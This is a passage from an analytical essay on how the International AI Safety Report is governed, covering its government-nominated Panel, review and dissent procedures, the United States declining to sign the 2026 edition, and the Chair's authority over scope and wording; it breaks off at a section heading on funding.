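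The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency's Data61, "Australia's representative" on the Panel for the 2026 edition. It also calls Fox, who worked at a university, a representative on its page about the 2025 edition. Officials may have chosen the word without much thought, and it doesn't show that either scientist took instructions from the government.

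Changes in membership suggest that some seats belonged to an office rather than to the person who filled them. Kenya replaced its nominee in 2025 with someone from the same ministry. The OECD replaced the director of its science and technology directorate with the deputy director. The US seat stayed in the Commerce Department when Warren took over from Khan, after the change of president in January 2025. Academic members, by contrast, mostly kept their seats from one list to the next, as one would expect if their governments had picked them for their expertise.

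Some Panel members probably speak for a ministry, some for themselves, and at least one for a group of researchers in their home country. A writer who gets a comment from the Panel may not know which. If a Commerce Department lawyer objects to a paragraph, for example, she could be giving her own reading of the evidence or the position of the US government.

### "Technical feedback only"

The opening pages of the January 2025 edition introduced the Panel with one sentence about who had nominated it, without describing the kind of comments its members had made. In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that the Panel "provided technical feedback only". They added that neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The 2026 edition repeats both sentences word for word. There seems to be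 no public explanation of why they were added.

Read literally, "technical feedback only" gives the Panel a narrower role than the 2024 rules, which don't confine its advice to technical matters. Members also helped shape the scope of the interim edition. If the new phrase is accurate, the role of governments' nominees had shrunk by late 2025.

But neither the Key Update nor the 2026 edition defines "technical", and it's hard to know what counts. A comment that a study tested too few people clearly does. Ireland's request that an earlier edition mention human rights is harder to classify, because it was about what a report on AI risk ought to cover. A similar request in 2025 would have been within the Panel's role only on a loose reading of the word.

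The phrase is also in the past tense, so it describes what the Panel did for one publication and doesn't forbid anything. A member who wanted to comment on tone or emphasis in the next edition could cite the 2024 rules, if they still apply.

The sentence about endorsement is a smaller change, since the Report had never recommended policies. The newer sentence adds that the Panel does not endorse any either, so an official whose government opposes new AI laws can sit on the Panel without appearing to support them.

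The Report's disclaimer changed in the opposite direction. In January and October 2025 it said that the Report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, the individual contributors or the supporting governments, and in February 2026 this became "does not necessarily represent". The older wording was odd because the Chair had the final say over the Report's text. The newer wording leaves open the possibility that some governments agree with the text.

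### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States had a nominee on the Panel from the start, and Warren held the seat in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries on the Panel in the Key Update of 15 October. By 3 February 2026 there were 29, and the United States was no longer listed. If the October count was up to date, the United States came off the list during the last three and a half months of work on the edition.

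When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed to a reporter that the United States had declined to sign it, though he said the US had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment, so Bengio's account is the only one available from someone directly involved.

If his account is right, the United States commented on drafts and refused to back the finished text. It is less certain whether the United States also left the Panel. Going by the published list and the count on Bengio's website, it was not a member for the 2026 edition, but there seems to be no public notice that it withdrew Warren or gave up its seat. It may have resigned, or the Secretariat may have removed its name because it would not support the text.

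It's also puzzling that there was anything to sign, because the 2024 rules don't ask governments to approve or endorse the Report. The closest thing to a signature is probably having a country's name in the opening pages. If Bengio meant this, the list of countries on the Panel is also a list of supporters. The press release from his office supports this reading, since it describes the Report as "backed by" the Panel. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the Panel gave only technical feedback, because a person can correct the technical details of a text without backing it.

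The episode also bears on whether Panel members serve as individuals. If Warren had served purely as an expert, the Report would have credited the United States for nominating her, whatever her government thought of the final text. Leaving the country off the list makes more sense if the seat belonged to the US government. This isn't conclusive, because the government may have withdrawn her earlier for some other reason, leaving no US nominee to credit.

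Either way, the 2026 list is an incomplete record of the governments that commented. According to Bengio, the United States saw and commented on at least one draft, but a reader who had only the Report would conclude that it took no part in the Panel's review. Its comments may have changed the text, and the writers would have had no obvious reason to undo those changes after it declined to sign.

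Nobody has publicly explained the American decision. Bengio's remarks are consistent with both an objection to something in the Report and a wider retreat from international agreements. The wider retreat is well documented. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That makes the second explanation plausible, but the evidence is only circumstantial. The Report doesn't govern anything, and the United States was apparently still counted as a member of the Panel three weeks after the debate.

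The effect on the review was probably small, because the American comments came in before the refusal, and American companies, writers and Senior Advisers still took part. The effect may be greater after publication, because no nominee had the job of promoting the 2026 edition in the country where most leading AI developers are based.

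## How comments are weighed and disagreements settled

A Panel member who objects to a passage can argue for a change but can't stop publication. If the argument fails, the member can ask the Chair to note the objection in the Report. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland seems to have done this so far. His two objections in the interim edition are the only review comments that readers can check against later editions.

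The UK government's 2024 rules cover all of this in four short paragraphs (28 and 31 to 33). They give the order of the steps but few instructions for carrying them out.

### From comments to edits

Under paragraph 28, the Secretariat collates the Panel's comments and coordinates edits to the draft. Collating involves judgement because, when 32 people comment on a long draft, some will make the same point in different words and others will ask for opposite changes. Whoever sorts these comments for the writers could fold a careful point about one experiment into a general request for more caution. The rules don't require the Secretariat to pass on comments word for word or to show members what other members wrote.

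The rules also give no criteria for accepting a comment, though the principles at the start help in some cases. Paragraph 9 limits the Report to high-quality sources, so a member can cite it when objecting to a study they think is poor. A writer can cite paragraph 11 to turn down a request for a policy recommendation. But the principles mostly don't cover disputes about emphasis. For example, no paragraph provides a way to resolve a disagreement between a member who thinks the pages on cyberattacks are too alarming and writers who think they are about right.

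No one has to answer a comment. A member whose suggestion the writers reject may have to compare the next draft with the last one to find out. Members can raise the matter at a Panel meeting, but the rules guarantee only two meetings for each report.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say only that the writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the people responsible for the draft. They describe the same process for all reviewers, whether government nominees, companies or professors. Under the 2024 rules, only Panel members' disagreements led to a search for consensus.

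"Where appropriate" is a reasonable standard for a survey of research, since deciding whether a criticism is correct takes judgement. Academic journals rely on judgement too, but their editors usually ask authors to answer each reviewer's points in writing, which makes an inconvenient point harder to ignore. The Report's published procedure doesn't include this step.

### Consensus and the Chair's decision

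Under paragraph 31, the Chair and Secretariat are to work towards consensus among Panel members on the Report's content. The paragraph doesn't define consensus, which could mean that every member agrees with the text or only that nobody objects strongly enough to keep arguing. The second is more realistic with more than thirty members and a summit approaching.

Under paragraph 8, reports should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, which makes consensus easier to reach. In the interim edition, for example, Bengio and his team wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Panel members who hold either view can accept that sentence because it reports the disagreement without taking a side.

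If writers added "some experts disagree" every time a nominee objected, they could make a fringe position seem to have much more support than it does. Paragraph 8 refers to disagreement in "the wider expert community", so one nominee's doubts shouldn't justify the phrase unless other researchers share them.

If the Panel doesn't reach consensus in its meetings, the Chair makes "a final decision on substance of the differing views" under paragraph 32. This presumably means that he decides how the text will treat the disputed point, in line with his authority over the Report's content. Suppose one member thinks a draft exaggerates how much AI helps novice hackers, and another thinks it understates this. The Secretariat might look for wording that both can accept, such as a sentence giving the result of each main study. If that fails, Bengio, as Chair, chooses the wording.

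The rules don't cover a disagreement between a united Panel and the Chair. Paragraph 31 is about consensus among the members, so if they all wanted a sentence removed, the Panel would have reached consensus, but Bengio, as Chair, could still keep it. Nothing public suggests this has happened, and it would be surprising if thirty governments' nominees all disagreed with the scientists writing the Report on a contested point about AI.

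### The near-final draft and the printed objection

In the last step, described in paragraph 33, the Panel receives a near-final version of the report, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

Only the interim edition has published confirmation that these steps took place. On a page headed "Differing views", Bengio's team reports that the Panel saw a near-final version and that members who still disagreed could have their disagreements noted. Two entries follow, both under Seoighe's name and country. They are in the third person and read like meeting minutes, so the Secretariat may have written or shortened them.

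The entries are on page 86, after the conclusion and a closing note by the Chair, so someone who reads only the executive summary won't see them. Neither Bengio nor the writers reply to them on that page. A footnote would have been easier to find, but there is no obvious place to put one when the complaint is about the tone of the whole report.

The rules set no maximum length for a differing view and no minimum time for members to decide whether they want one. They also don't establish whether the Chair may edit the view or print a reply, or whether the view belongs to the member or to the government. The lack of a minimum time could matter a lot to an official, who may need a ministry's permission before putting the country's name to a public objection, while a professor could decide the same day.

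The option of having an objection printed may have more effect as a threat than when it is used. By the near-final stage, Bengio has a summit deadline to meet, and a named objection from a large country could dominate the press coverage. He therefore has a reason to soften a sentence if a member would otherwise ask for a footnote. But he can also refuse, leave the sentence as it is and print the objection. It is not known whether any member has bargained this way, and successful bargaining would leave no trace in the published text.

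### No public record of the comments

No comments, replies or minutes of Panel meetings seem to be public, apart from Seoighe's two entries, and no freedom of information releases are known. The UK government's web page for the rules describes noting dissenting views as a way of "promoting transparency", but doesn't mention publishing any other comments. The government's page for the 2025 edition offers translations of the executive summary but doesn't seem to include a file of comments.

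This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3 of the rules, which says the process "should be open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality. That could mean only that the public should know the steps, in which case the government complied by publishing the rules. It could also mean that the public should know what reviewers asked for and how the writers responded. The IPCC, which the UK government cited as an inspiration for the rules, publishes reviewers' comments with the writers' replies, but the UK did not adopt this practice.

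A freedom of information request might obtain some of the material, since most of the Secretariat works for a UK government body. But the UK's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for information whose release would harm relations with other countries, or that another state supplied in confidence. Officials would probably cite these to withhold nominees' comments, and could cite the exemption for commercial interests to withhold the companies' comments.

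Confidential review lets a nominee raise a half-formed doubt or drop a bad argument without embarrassing a government, and lets a company correct an error about its own model without drawing attention to it. But outsiders see only the finished text, so they can't tell whether the writers ignored good criticism or gave in to bad criticism.

### What happened to Ireland's objections

Seoighe's entries are valuable because they partly avoid this problem. Under the rules, the May 2024 and January 2025 editions were two iterations of one report, so the interim edition served as a kind of published draft. A reader can see what Ireland asked for in the first iteration and look for it in the second.

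In his first entry, he expressed concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described AI's future as not predetermined, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, and that this might reduce the Report's influence on policymakers. He didn't claim that any particular finding was wrong.

The interim edition partly supports Seoighe's objection. The first highlight of its executive summary begins with benefits, including greater wellbeing and new scientific discoveries, and its conclusion says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But the next sentence of that highlight lists scams, biased decisions and privacy violations, and the document has a long chapter on risks and none on benefits. Seoighe objected to the cumulative effect, which is hard for writers to fix and for others to measure.

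In the second entry, Seoighe made requests for future editions rather than disagreeing with the text before the Panel. He wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and coverage of regulatory as well as technical approaches to reducing these risks. He also asked for the Report to explain the importance of human rights assessments before companies develop and deploy AI systems, and called their absence "a significant omission".

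Ireland's request on regulation came close to the limits of the Report's scope. Describing laws that might reduce a risk doesn't break the ban on policy recommendations. But the interim edition had covered only technical methods and explicitly left out how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, so Ireland was asking for the Report to be widened as well as improved.

| Seoighe's points, May 2024 | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
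|---|---|---|
| The tone is too negative | A new statement near the start that AI helps people and organisations in most applications | Benefits in healthcare, research and education mentioned in the executive summary |
| Cover information, education and democratic processes | A section on manipulation of public opinion, which the interim edition also covered; no section on education | Sections on influence and manipulation, human autonomy and societal resilience; no section on education |
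| Include regulatory approaches | A section on societal challenges for risk management and policymaking | A note that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some risk management practices into law |
| Explain the importance of rights assessments | Fundamental rights impact assessments named in a table | Broader human rights concerns left to other assessments |

In January 2025, Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Ireland had raised objections about human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with them in later versions. He probably meant the Secretariat, since Bengio is based in Montreal and eight of the ten Secretariat staff listed in that edition worked at the UK AI Safety Institute. If so, Seoighe, who has spoken more openly about the review than any other member, credited the Secretariat rather than the Chair or the writers with resolving Ireland's objections.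 That would fit the Secretariat's job of coordinating edits, though he may have been using "the UK" as shorthand for the whole project.

The closest match to Seoighe's request in the UK government's January 2025 edition is probably one row in a table of 26 risk management practices. The row defines an impact assessment as a tool for assessing the potential effects of a technology or project, with the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act as its example. On the surrounding pages, the report also argues that risk assessment should start at the earliest design stages, and criticises AI developers for relying too much on tests of finished models. This is close to Seoighe's point about acting before development and deployment, but the argument comes from safety engineering, not human rights.

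In the interview, Seoighe said the Irish side had wanted "a reference" to the impact on individuals and their human rights, and called this one small part of its input. The 2025 edition includes such a reference. But in May 2024 he had asked for more, an account of why rights assessments matter and how they reduce risk, and a table row does little to provide that. He may have lowered his expectations during the negotiations, or may just have been speaking generously the day after publication.

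The Chair's own priorities got much more space. In his closing note to the interim edition, Bengio named two topics that he wanted the next publication to cover in more detail, the global "AI Divide" and the environment. He didn't mention human rights there. The section on the environment grew from about two pages to eleven, while the Report as a whole less than tripled in length. The writers may have had far more research to draw on for energy use than for rights assessments, but the comparison suggests that a topic on the Chair's list did better than one on the differing-views page.

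It's also unclear whether Ireland caused the changes. Any of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2025 edition could have asked for a mention of rights. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, between the two editions, so the writers had good reason to cite its impact assessments whatever the Panel had said.

Ireland's objections may have led to the appointment of an adviser as well as a sentence in the report. Susan Leavy, whom Seoighe described as an AI ethicist, joined the Senior Advisers for the edition after the interim one. There's no evidence that Bengio appointed her because of the objections, but the timing is suggestive, and appointing an ethicist would be a sensible response to a complaint that the writers had neglected human rights.

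The complaint about tone is harder to trace. The 2025 edition's introductory page says that AI helps individuals and organisations be more effective "most of the time, in most applications", which the equivalent page of the interim edition did not. The addition could be a response to the complaint. In the interview, Seoighe defended the Report's concentration on risks, saying its purpose was to examine what could go wrong. This is compatible with his earlier view, since a report can list dangers without sounding hopeless, but he no longer seemed troubled by the balance.

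The 2026 Report at least partly undid whatever Ireland had won on human rights. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Report to emerging risks and named human rights among the broader concerns that other assessments would consider, though the writers could still mention rights assessments as one tool among many. Leavy remained a Senior Adviser, and Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in July 2025, when Bengio was completing the planning phase. The 2026 contents list does not indicate that Seoighe objected again.

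### Why later editions have no differing-views section

Neither the January 2025 nor the February 2026 edition lists a differing-views section in its contents. The rules also allow footnotes, which a contents list wouldn't show. The most obvious places for an Irish footnote have none. The 2025 table that names rights assessments has no comment from a Panel member, and the 2026 footnote on the narrower scope gives only the writers' explanation. A member's footnote could still appear elsewhere in either edition, though none seems to have attracted public attention.

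The lack of printed objections doesn't show that everyone agreed on the substance. In the UK government's 2025 edition, the contributors, including the Panel, write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities and risks. They may still have agreed on the wording, since people who disagree about AI can agree that a text describes their disagreement fairly. The 2026 edition's page about the Report no longer includes this statement of disagreement.

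Alternatively, the writers may have resolved members' objections by changing the text before publication. Seoighe's account supports this for Ireland in 2025. The writers also had more time than for the interim edition, so they could negotiate over passages they would earlier have had to leave alone.

Some members may have had objections and kept them private. The UK government expects members to promote the findings at home, which is awkward for anyone with a published objection. The interim edition offers some support for this reading, since 31 of the 32 members had no differing view printed and it's unlikely that all of them were happy with a report written so quickly. Many of their complaints were probably too minor to raise publicly. Others may have come from officials who didn't want a personal judgement to look like their government's position.

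The last possibility is that the option to have dissent noted fell out of use. This is less likely for the January 2025 edition, which the rules explicitly covered. For 2026 the evidence is mixed. In July 2025, the UK government still stated, on a page that looked ahead to the next publication, that dissenting views could be noted. But the procedure formally applied only to the first two publications, and the 2026 description of the review mentions neither a search for consensus nor a right to have a disagreement noted. The phrase "technical feedback only", in use since the UK government's first Key Update, also suggests the option may have lapsed, because a complaint about tone like Seoighe's might not count as technical.

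The 2026 edition has no section recording a differing view. Full agreement is the least convincing explanation, because the United States refused to sign that edition and could have used such a section to explain its position. It may have left the Panel before the near-final stage and lost the right to record a differing view. It may also have preferred to stay out altogether, since a footnote objecting to one passage could imply that it accepted the rest.

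Changes before publication are probably the main explanation for January 2025, because the procedure was in force and the one member known to have objected says the team responded. There is no comparable account from a member for 2026. It is unclear whether the Panel received a near-final draft that year, and without one the members would have had no occasion to use the option.

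## What the Chair decides

As Chair, Bengio makes the final decision on almost everything the Panel advises on. Paragraph 17 of the UK government's 2024 rules gives the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the Report, the membership of the writing team, and the content, including the wording of the final version. Paragraph 19 also lets him appoint the Senior Advisers, the senior researchers who criticise the draft. Because he has authority over the content, he also decides what happens to their criticism.

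The rules put some limits on the Chair. Writers and advisers should come from a range of backgrounds, and the process should include experts with a range of views. The Chair can't add policy recommendations and doesn't set the timetable, and paragraph 13 leaves the planning of later reports to the Secretariat. But nobody has the job of holding him to the principles, and the rules provide no appeal, no deputy and no way to replace him. A Panel member who thought the writing team was one-sided could say so at a meeting chaired by Bengio.

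Paragraph 17 covered only the first two publications, so these powers are partly inferred for the 2026 edition. That edition doesn't mention final authority, but Bengio very likely kept it, since there is no sign that anyone else acquired it.

### Two decisions about scope

Bengio has narrowed the Report's scope twice. In the interim edition he limited it to general-purpose AI, which left out systems built for one task or a few, such as playing chess. The Panel had helped to shape this scope. In his closing note, Bengio said he was confident that the restriction was right, but admitted that AI comes in so many forms that any subgroup is hard to define cleanly.

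The 2026 change removed risks rather than systems. In the UK government's January 2025 edition, bias has about eight pages, the environment eleven, and privacy and copyright five each. Together they fill roughly 30% of the chapter on risks. A footnote in the 2026 edition gives these four as examples of what was removed, so other topics may have been removed too. The 2025 sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration have no counterpart in the 2026 contents list, though the 2026 edition may discuss both subjects in other sections. In 2024 Bengio had said he wanted to cover the AI divide in more detail.

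The new boundary follows the Bletchley Declaration fairly closely. As Bengio and colleagues recount, governments singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI, and recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns. Scams and non-consensual intimate images stayed in, and both are already happening, so the boundary doesn't separate present harms from future ones. Bengio could have argued for keeping privacy, since the 2025 edition warned that people could use AI to infer sensitive facts about individuals from large amounts of data, which presumably gets easier as models improve.

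The change is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 4 of the UK government's rules, which has no end date. Under that paragraph, reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. The 2024 restriction was consistent with this because it excluded types of system. The 2026 change kept general-purpose AI in scope but excluded some of its risks. This isn't a clear breach, because paragraph 4 is only an aim and a report that tried to cover every risk would probably cover many of them badly. But it is a large decision, and the only public explanation is a few sentences in a foreword and a note on focus.

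Bengio doesn't name anyone he consulted. The Panel seems most likely, given its role in 2024, but "extensive consultation" could also mean the Senior Advisers, the UK government or researchers outside the project. Public objections are also hard to find. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland had the clearest reason to object, since he had asked for more on human rights in 2024. Among the outside reviewers, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation still commented on the 2026 draft, but that is weak evidence of what they thought of the narrower scope.

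### The choice of writers

Bengio changed most of the writing team between the two full editions, including everyone at the top of it.

| | May 2024 and January 2025 | October 2025 Key Update | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific lead | Sören Mindermann | No such post | No such post |
| Lead writers | Daniel Privitera | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |
| Chapter leads | No such post | No such post | Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray |
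| Later role of Mindermann and Privitera | | "Interim Lead 2026" | Advisers to the Chair for planning, then consultants |

Bengio kept most of the Senior Advisers for the 2026 edition but replaced most of the writers. Of the 32 Senior Advisers on the January 2025 edition, 23 stayed on. Only 13 of the 33 people on the 2026 team had written for the January 2025 edition, and Philip Fox was the only one of the nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers who had.

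The titles in the table suggest that Mindermann and Privitera ran the project until July 2025, when Clare and Prunkl took over. If so, the new lead writers probably inherited the narrower scope instead of choosing it.

The change of leaders also moved the drafting away from Mila, Bengio's institute. Mindermann worked there, but neither of the new lead writers does. One core writer, Shalaleh Rismani, is from Mila.

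It is harder to tell whether the new team leans towards Bengio's views. Emma Strubell, known for her research on AI's energy use, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, as one would expect after the environment was dropped as a topic. Two researchers joined from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. But Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, stayed on. Nobody has published the reasons for these choices, and some people may have left because they were busy.

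### The note on o3

Bengio's clearest use of his power over content is a two-page "Chair's note" near the front of the January 2025 edition. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Bengio added the note to cover this announcement before the report was published on 29 January.

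In the note, he wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even speed up, and said they could have "profound implications for AI risks". He also noted that there was no public information yet about how well o3 handled real, open-ended work. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had improved since the team wrote the risk assessments.

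That last instruction makes the note more important than its length suggests. Three of the edition's key findings have a footnote referring readers to it. One is that progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The contributors had agreed to leave that question open, but the note nudges readers towards the faster end of that range.

There's no mention of a review in the note or the pages around it. Bengio refers to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January, so he or his team was still revising the note in the last nine days before publication. The Panel may have seen an earlier version if its near-final draft arrived in January, and colleagues at Mila or in the Secretariat presumably read the note. A full round of comments from thirty governments' nominees in those nine days seems very unlikely. Knott, in *2025 AI Safety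 Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, calls the note a "last minute" addition, which is how it would look to any reader.

The lack of review probably did little damage. The first Key Update, published nine months later, reported that letting models use more computing power on each question had indeed produced large gains, and that several models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also reported low success rates on realistic workplace tasks, which fits the note's caution. But a team under the same Chair wrote the update, so it isn't an independent check.

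Bengio also labelled the note as his own and wrote part of it in the first person, so readers could tell it apart from the text that others had reviewed. The 2026 contents page lists no similar note. The Key Updates now cover new models, with contributions from writers and advisers.

### The Chair's final say and the writers' "full discretion"

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". The two earlier editions have almost the same sentence, with "collectively" in place of "jointly". Yet the 2024 rules gave Bengio alone, as Chair, the final decision on content, so he and the writers couldn't both have had full discretion over a sentence they disagreed about.

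The two statements are consistent if "full discretion" means freedom from outside control. On that reading, no government or company can dictate to Bengio and the writers as a group, and the Chair settles disagreements within it. The 2026 sentence supports this reading because it appears under the heading "Independence" and begins "Under the leadership of the Chair". Stephen Casper also recalls that writers had to take up feedback from the Report's formal chairs, which supports it too.

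Bengio confuses this on his website by attributing full discretion to the "over 100 AI experts" who contributed. Taken literally, that would include the Panel, so governments' nominees would have had control over the text. The wording is almost certainly just imprecise, but imprecision like this makes the Report's independence hard to determine.

In practice the writers must decide most of what goes into the Report, because it runs to some 220 pages and a Chair with other jobs could not settle every sentence. His authority matters when people disagree. The rules let Panel members have a differing view printed, but a writer who loses an argument has no such right. Writers are still named in the Report and share the credit for it.

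The disclaimer gives the Chair and contributors some protection from having the text's views attributed to them. The UK government's second Key Update, in November 2025, was the first publication to state that the text "does not necessarily represent" the views of the Chair or of any particular contributor. Earlier disclaimers left out "necessarily".

The older wording contradicts the January 2025 edition, which includes two pages of Bengio's own views on o3. The newer wording avoids this contradiction, though nobody seems to have explained the change publicly. Without those pages, the older wording would make sense even though the Chair had the final say, because he can vouch for a survey's description of a position without sharing it.

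### One person or a committee

Speed is the most practical reason to give one person the decision. Bengio and his team produced the interim edition in about six months, and he could add a note on R1 within days of its release. A committee of thirty governments would have struggled to do either. A single decision-maker can also keep the chapters consistent, and no government can block a finding it dislikes. Readers who think the Report is wrong also know who is responsible.

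The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests a different arrangement for the UN's panel, in which an advisory council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority. Under these rules, 22 of the 33 members of the Report's Panel in January 2025 could have rewritten a sentence against Bengio's wishes, and 12 could have blocked the final text.

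The initiative accepted this to gain political support. Governments may find it harder to ignore a text they have voted for, and Bengio's arrangement gives them no vote. This is a disadvantage, though it's unclear how large. The United States declined to support the 2026 edition, but it might also have voted against the text if it had been given a vote.

The main argument against a single decision-maker is that the Report depends on one person's judgement where judgement matters most. After a meeting of experts in July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment noted that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with geopolitical tensions. When evidence is weak, the Chair has more discretion over the wording. If he is too worried about a risk, or not worried enough, the people best placed to correct him are mostly his own appointees, with the main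 exception of the Panel, which can only advise.

Carnegie also concluded that no single institution or process could lead on its own. If several bodies assess AI risks independently, a mistake by one Chair does less harm. That safeguard is weaker when the same person leads more than one body. Bengio justified the narrower scope partly by pointing to the UN's scientific panel, which he now co-chairs.

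### Bengio's own views and his role at LawZero

Bengio is one of the best-known advocates of taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, and he has kept up that advocacy as Chair. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a blog post written seven months into the job, he argues for regulation, treaties and the precautionary principle, and says society still isn't taking extreme risks seriously enough. He cites the interim edition several times as a source of evidence. A reader could reasonably wonder whether he holds his work as Chair to a different standard from his advocacy.

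Published criticism of how Bengio has used his powers as Chair is hard to find. Peter Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* takes its title from the number of posts Bengio holds, but most critics have disputed his views on risk. One of these critics is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, who broadly shares Bengio's fears, is a Senior Adviser, and LeCun is not. LeCun's job at Meta when Bengio was choosing the advisers may be enough to explain this apparent imbalance.

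Other critics asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe, because it would "suck all the air out of the room" and draw attention away from harms to human rights that AI already causes. In the blog post, he replies that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change for the sake of child labour. This is a good answer about public debate, but it works less well for a report of limited length, where more pages on one risk leave fewer for others. Loss of control, the risk most closely associated with Bengio, took up about 10% of the risk chapter in January 2025 and about 15% in 2026. Its section got slightly shorter, but its share grew because the 2026 report cut other material, including the sections on bias and privacy.

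The wording of the Report gives less support to the suspicion. According to the UK government's published summary of the January 2025 edition, current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, and experts' views on whether it will happen in the coming years range from implausible to likely. That is much more even-handed than the blog post. The interim edition has one lapse, in its conclusion, which states that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. This is close to a policy recommendation and to what Bengio argues under his own name. Another writer may have drafted it, but Bengio had the authority to remove it.

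Bengio tries to separate his role as Chair from his views as a researcher. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that Transformer published on the day of the 2026 launch, he was speaking as a researcher when he said that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. He also worried that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power. The 2026 edition has no section on market concentration, so the scope he approved doesn't simply follow his personal concerns.

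Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop safer kinds of AI, and it stands to gain funding and attention if governments become more worried about losing control of AI. He kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, and in the blog post he discounts some arguments for faster development because they come from people with money at stake. Critics could apply the same test to him, although a non-profit's interest is weaker than that of a company selling models. He discloses the connection by listing LawZero beside his name in the 2026 edition. But the 2024 rules have no procedure for the Chair to step aside, so Bengio would still decide the final wording if a draft assessed LawZero's own line of research.

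## How independent the report is of the governments that review it

No government can order a change to the Report, but about thirty can request changes through their nominees. Governments can therefore influence the Report more easily than they can control it. The UK can influence it more easily than the others can, because it also employs most of the staff who handle the nominees' comments.

### The wording of the claims

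In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed that the scientists writing it "should have complete independence". He repeated the sentence word for word in the UK government's January 2025 edition. It is missing from his 2026 foreword, perhaps only because the promise was no longer new.

"Complete independence" is a promise by the UK government to the writers. The other governments on the Panel aren't party to it, and no text of the agreement seems to be public. The UK government's 2024 rules don't use the word "independent". They come closest in paragraph 6, which calls for "objectivity and impartiality" in judging evidence, and in the paragraph that gives the Chair the final decision. The main evidence for the promise is Bengio's own account, though he would have had good reason to complain if the UK had broken it.

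In all three editions, the writers have "full discretion" over the content, so they can accept or reject a suggestion from a ministry's nominee.

The UK government made a much stronger claim on its web page for the 2025 edition: "There was no industry or government influence over the content." Influence includes successful persuasion. If an official on the Panel pointed out that a paragraph misdescribed a study and the writer corrected it, the writer would still have had full discretion, but the claim would be false because a government's representative would have influenced the content.

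The rest of the page makes the sentence hard to take literally. The page's subtitle describes the Report as written by experts "including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations". Right after the denial of any influence, the page mentions "valuable input" from civil society and industry, and says that the Chair and writers included feedback "where needed". The officials who drafted the sentence probably meant that no company or government had dictated anything. If so, they chose the wrong word to make the same claim as Bengio.

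On its page for Bengio's interim edition, the government overstated the Panel's role by describing the work as "overseen by" the Panel. Under the rules for both editions, the Panel could only advise.

### Commissioning and the choice of Chair

Governments had the most influence before drafting began, when the UK government's statement at Bletchley set the Report's subject, form and deadline.

In that statement the UK said it had commissioned Bengio, but in a press release the same day it said "countries have agreed" that he would lead the work. Both can be true if the UK picked him and nobody objected. The arrangement seems to have continued. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, says the UK government also commissioned the 2026 edition.

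It isn't public whether the UK considered anyone else, or whether it could have dismissed Bengio partway through an edition. His appointment was for a limited time, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* confirms it only for 2025. A Chair who needs one government to renew his appointment has some reason to keep that government happy. This incentive was probably weak for Bengio, because he was already famous and had other work, and his resignation in protest would have hurt the UK more than him.

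Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the sharpest published criticism of the UK's role. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which followed the Carnegie Endowment's expert meeting of July 2024, they write that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. The UK has said that the Chair and the Panel agreed on the rules, but it published them on the day it presented the Panel. Perhaps officials wrote the rules and the nominees accepted them.

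These critics were not hostile to the project. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, is listed as Secretariat staff in the January 2025 edition, and another author, Kwan Yee Ng, has been on the writing team for all three editions. The paper has many authors, who did not necessarily agree with every point in it.

The UK could set the rules alone, and it gave the final decision on content to a scientist who doesn't work for the UK government. Thirty governments negotiating the rules together would probably have kept more power for themselves.

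### Who pays

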